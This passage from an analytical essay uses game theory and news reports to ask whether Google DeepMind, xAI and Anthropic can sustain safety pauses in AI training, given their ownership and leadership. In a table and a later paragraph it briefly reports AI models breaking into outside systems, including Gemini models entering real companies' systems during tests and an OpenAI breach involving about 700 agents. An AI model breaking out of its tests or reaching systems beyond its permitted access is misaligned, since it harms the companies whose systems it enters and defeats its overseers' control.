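In the table of principals, halving the investors' influence turns a refusal into a delay, but there is little evidence that this happened. Anthropic had restrained itself before it had any public shareholders. Axios reported that it paused some training in the summer, when reassigned teams had to meet security targets before returning to their usual work. Amodei has also said that the company held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). These cases show that the founders' new voting share was not necessary for such restraint, but not what Anthropic would have done under ordinary owners, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust already existed then.

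No one tested the protection in November either. The investors who bid up the shares were not trying to overturn the decision, and shareholders seldom remove directors over a six-week delay, even at a company with ordinary voting rights. The protection matters more when a pause is long, the share price is falling and a large investor wants new management.

Investors who can't outvote Anthropic's founders can still make a pause harder by driving down the share price. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has contracted for, and it may have to raise more money to pay for it. A low share price would mean raising less money for each share sold. It would also make it harder to keep staff whom rivals want to hire, because many of them own shares.

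The founders must decide in January whether the new safeguards are good enough. They can extend the delay without asking shareholders, and they can also end it, because no pledge binds them. If a rival has released a stronger model by then and the shares have dropped, an extension would be far better evidence against prediction 1 than the first six weeks of the delay.

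## Google DeepMind and xAI: laboratories under a parent company or one founder

Google DeepMind and xAI have shorter chains of command than Anthropic, where seven founders can together outvote the shareholders but a trust chooses most of the board. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, and Sundar Pichai runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk founded xAI and controls SpaceX, which absorbed it in February 2026. If the unitary model fits any laboratories, it should fit these two. Leaders of both have spoken in favour of slowing down, but there is no public sign that either laboratory has ever paused training for safety reasons.

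### How DeepMind lost its independence

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. The founders wanted Google's money and computers but hoped to keep control of what they built. 9to5Google described a contract from the year before the sale, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Under the agreement, an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

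DeepMind's managers later asked for more independence, suggesting a partial spin-off or a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, according to a summary of a Wall Street Journal report (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Instead, an ethics board of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work. If the talks had succeeded, people outside Google's management might now be able to hold back a Gemini model, as OpenAI's safety committee can with OpenAI's models.

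In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI research group. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the merger would speed up progress and make the resulting systems safer. They said the new division's research would also "help power the next generation of our products and services". In 2025 the division's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also became Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai in that role, as Semafor noted.

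In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. Kavukcuoglu now runs it as a senior vice president under Pichai. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that some employees saw the lesser title as a further loss of influence for the laboratory. In Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), Google denied this and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and its autonomy in research. That autonomy does not include the right to stop selling Gemini.

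### What a parent's other businesses change

In the two-laboratory game, a parent company's income changes a laboratory's patience threshold only if that income depends on who pauses. Alphabet can presumably afford to pause, but its wealth alone makes no difference to the threshold. If laboratory A's parent earns an extra 10 per period from advertising whatever happens, all four of A's payoffs rise by 10 and the threshold is (15−13)/(15−11), which is still 0.5.

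Alphabet also shares in Anthropic's payoff through Google's stake in the company. Suppose A is Alphabet, B is Anthropic, and A counts 14 percent of B's payoff as its own.

| | A's original payoff | With 14 percent of B's |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3.42 |
| A continues, B pauses | 5 | 5 |
| A pauses, B continues | 0 | 0.7 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1.14 |

A's threshold falls to (5−3.42)/(5−1.14), or about 0.41. If A pauses alone, it now loses 0.44 per period instead of 1, because it receives a share of B's gains. The stake does not offset any losses to OpenAI.

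Google's search business has the opposite effect. Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, reported that Google put Gemini 3 into Search on the day it released the model. If Google stopped improving Gemini while its rivals continued, it would expose Search, its most valuable product, to competition from ChatGPT. If this exposure reduced A's payoff from pausing alone by 0.6, A would lose 1.04 per period by pausing alone, slightly more than in the original game.

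Google's cloud business gives it a reason to release cheap models often. It released four versions of Flash, its line of small, fast models, in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Demand from paying developers was growing, computing power was scarce, and Flash models need less of it. Micah Hill-Smith, head of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without it. If he is right, Google should find it easier than either of them to pause its largest models.

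### A delay that looked like caution

In May 2026 Google said it would release its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and was still testing the model at the start of September. Ranking the leading laboratories' caution by the gap between their flagship releases would have put Google first that summer, even though it had planned to release the model earlier.

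The reported causes had little to do with safety. The model was worse at coding than its competitors. According to PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report, many layers of people had a say in the release, and rival factions were each building their own coding tools. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro* located these overlapping projects in DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and the consumer product teams. Google also had to fit each model into search, maps and YouTube, according to a passage of the Bloomberg report that Siegler quoted. Shao cited the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Google had also rejected candidate models because they improved too little on Flash.

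*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (Axios, 2026) reports that employees said the company had neglected coding while it defended search from ChatGPT. Google disputed that morale was to blame. The only reported activity related to safety was testing with the US government, which Google's spokesperson did not give as a reason for the delay.

Google took months longer to ship this model than Pichai had announced, although he wanted to ship it and nobody seems to have opposed him. This is the part of Allison's account that Krasner conceded, that an organization can deliver something other than what its leader decided. Google could still be good at pausing, because shipping a good coding model required four groups with their own projects to cooperate, whereas halting a large training run would only require them to stop using the computers.

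### Hassabis's condition

Hassabis has long said that he would slow down if others did too. After Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, Semafor observed that he and Amodei had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In an interview that Fortune (2026) quoted in April, Hassabis said, "We're only one actor in this now," and mentioned five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories.

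In July Hassabis published a plan for the United States to set up a standards body. Laboratories would give the body each new model 30 days before launch, and if it found major risks, they could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reported. Hassabis told Axios that the heads of the other major laboratories agreed with the plan in broad terms (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). In September he endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay. Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, said slower releases were worth considering but wanted more discussion of how to carry them out (*DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, 凤凰网, 2026, relaying the Financial Times).

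Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place on Artificial Analysis's index in late October, although only selected users could try it.

Hassabis had supported a slowdown on the condition that others joined, and there was none to join. He therefore did not break his word, and his statements and Google's releases are both consistent with the same payoffs.

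Hassabis no longer had the authority to promise a slowdown when he endorsed Amodei's essay. He had been chairman for five weeks, and Kavukcuoglu was in charge of Gemini. Pichai and Hassabis had explained the change to staff in separate messages, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote about getting the next steps towards AGI right for humanity. Pichai, who could set the pace, wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier."

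### Musk and the six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Musk signed it. A Nevada business filing shows that he had incorporated xAI on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter came out. He announced the company in July, and Fortune (2023) reported the launch alongside his call for a pause and his years of warnings about AI.

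Despite the appearance of hypocrisy, xAI did not break the pause the letter called for. Its first model, Grok, came out in November 2023 and was weaker than GPT-4. Musk would have lost nothing from the pause, because a company without a model has nothing to give up when everyone stops at GPT-4's level, and it gains six months to catch up.

His later record is just as mixed:

- In August 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models, according to Fortune (2024).
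- In July 2025 he said he would want to be there to see advanced AI even if it turned out badly for humanity, as Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported.
- By early 2026 xAI's former safety team had left. Musk's answer was that safety was everybody's job, according to Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.
- In July 2026 he proposed that rival laboratories review one another's models before release, with the government as a last resort, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reported.

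Two months later Musk wrote "Dario is right" about Amodei's plan to pace the frontier. Berkowitz found this shocking because Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter. On 10 November, Musk admitted that the coming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and forecast that Grok 5 would surpass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

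Most of this fits the aim of catching up, preferably while the leaders slow down. Musk was behind when he signed the letter and still behind when he endorsed Amodei's plan. In July 2026 he had called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" (Washington Examiner, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026). By then a rival was renting computing sites that SpaceX had built for Grok. Musk still insisted that he would "never give up" (The Standard, *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*). Sincere fear of AI would also explain his support for slowing down, but it would less easily explain the forecast.

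### One person with two thresholds

A laboratory has unity if one person or body can decide for it, and consistency if one fixed set of payoffs explains its decisions over time. Unity does not guarantee consistency, because a group with a dictator escapes Arrow's theorem only by adopting the dictator's preferences, which may also be inconsistent. People who defend the unitary model by pointing to a powerful chief executive tend to assume that a laboratory with unity will also have consistency.

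Economists have a standard model of present bias, a kind of inconsistency, which David Laibson applied to saving in 1997. Besides applying the ordinary discount factor δ, a person with present bias multiplies the value of everything after the current period by a further number β, which is less than 1. Suppose a founder with a δ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 decides everything at laboratory A.

In December he considers a mutual pause that would begin in January. All the payoffs lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and does not affect the choice. As in the original game, keeping the pause is worth 7.5 and cheating is worth 6.5, so he sincerely promises to keep it. In January the first payoff, 3 for keeping the pause or 5 for cheating, is immediate and counts in full, while later payoffs still count half. Keeping the pause is now worth 3 + 0.5 × 4.5, or 5.25, and cheating is worth 5 + 0.5 ×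 1.5, or 5.75, so he breaks his promise.

The founder's patience threshold is 0.5 when he makes the promise and 1/(1+β), or about 0.67, when he has to keep it. The investors wanted a pause in January but refused to keep it in February because their rival had stopped, whereas the founder would have changed his mind even if he had known all along that the rival would stop.

Musk's record does not prove that he is inconsistent in this sense. His support for a state law in 2024 is hard to reconcile with his view in 2026 that government should come last, but he owned a much larger AI business by then, so his payoffs may have changed. Few outsiders could tell a change in his payoffs from a change of mood. In practice, a partner in a mutual pause would need to know how often he will act unexpectedly.

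Let m be the chance, in each period, that B's founder ends a mutual pause for reasons A cannot foresee. Compared with a permanent race, each period of the pause gains A 2 if B keeps it and loses A 1 if B doesn't, for an average of 2−3m, and the pause survives to the next period with probability 1−m. Keeping the pause is therefore worth (2−3m)/(1−δ(1−m)) more than racing. If A breaks the pause itself, it gains 4 for one period, provided B has not broken it at the same moment, for an average of 4(1−m). A keeps the pause when

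δ ≥ (2−m)/(4(1−m)²).

| Chance per period that B's founder ends the pause | A's patience threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 percent | 0.59 |
| 20 percent | 0.70 |
| 30 percent | 0.87 |

Above about 36 percent, no amount of patience is enough to sustain a pause, so even a moderately erratic founder can spoil it for a perfectly reliable partner.

One person's control of a laboratory also helps a pause, because it makes the threat to resume if rivals cheat more credible. OpenAI's rivals have to guess whether its staff would accept resuming. Nobody at xAI is likely to stop Musk from doing so, which makes his threat highly credible. He could also keep a pause going against his investors' wishes. But he could end one within hours, while people who want to end a pause at a divided laboratory have to persuade others first, which takes time and may leak to the press.

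### Why these two have not paused

Google and xAI both made a pause commitment in May 2024, when they and 14 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Neither Google nor xAI has announced that it stopped developing or deploying a model because of this promise, and outsiders cannot check whether either should have.

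| | Safety pauses in training in 2026 | Place in the race that summer | Known break-ins by its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several | At or near the front | Yes, including Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Two | At or near the front | Yes, during tests |
| Google DeepMind | None known | Behind | Yes, during tests |
| xAI | None known | Behind | None known |

The table supports several explanations equally well for why only two laboratories paused. Those two may have paused because they had missions and restless staff, while the others were under a parent company or a founder. They were also the two in front, and a laboratory that is already behind has more reason to fear losing further ground.

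Google's releases that autumn partly test that explanation, because they continued after Google reached the top of an index in October. But Google had led the index for only three weeks when it released Neon. Releases are also poor evidence about training, since a company can sell finished models while it holds back the next one.

Incidents do not clearly distinguish the laboratories. Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), but it announced no halt. OpenAI's breach, which involved about 700 agents, was probably more serious, so Google may have had less to respond to. xAI may have had no such incident, or it may have missed one, which is more likely now that its safety team has gone.

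The laboratories also differ in what they tell the public. Anthropic revealed its summer pause only after most of the training had resumed. If Google had stopped a training run for three weeks in August, the most visible result would have been a late model, and Google had a late model anyway. Alphabet and SpaceX have so many other businesses that an idle training run would be hard to spot in their accounts. The lack of announced pauses at Google and xAI is therefore weaker evidence about them than the announced pauses are about their rivals.

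### Predictions 1 and 7 under a single command

Both companies' behavior fits Prediction 1, that no laboratory pauses alone if it would lose ground by doing so. Both are weak tests of the prediction, because a laboratory that never thought its models dangerous enough to justify a pause would have behaved the same way. Google is the more informative case because it had an incident, money to spare, other businesses to fall back on, and a share in one of the rivals that would have gained from its absence. If any laboratory could have paused alone with little loss, Google could have, but as far as outsiders know, it didn't.

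According to prediction 7, a chief executive's pledge is the laboratory's pledge and lasts as long as the payoffs favor it. The first part of this prediction fails at Google DeepMind, where for years Hassabis spoke for the laboratory about slowing down but Pichai had the final say over its products. Rivals who listened to Hassabis would have learned little about Pichai's plans.

Google has also dropped a public promise before. In 2018, after staff protested against a military contract, it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted the pledge in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider, according to Nolan, and some of the London staff began trying to form a union. Unlike OpenAI's employees in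 2023, they did not reverse the decision. The market for military AI had grown a great deal since 2018, so the unitary model can explain the change by payoffs if it treats Google, rather than its AI laboratory, as the player.

Musk can clearly commit xAI to a pause, but he has made very few commitments. His statement that "Dario is right" doesn't bind him to anything, and the 2023 letter asked for a pause that would have suited a newcomer. If Grok 5 does pass its rivals early in 2027, Musk will begin to have something to lose by slowing down, and his next decision about training will be much better evidence of his payoffs than anything he has signed.
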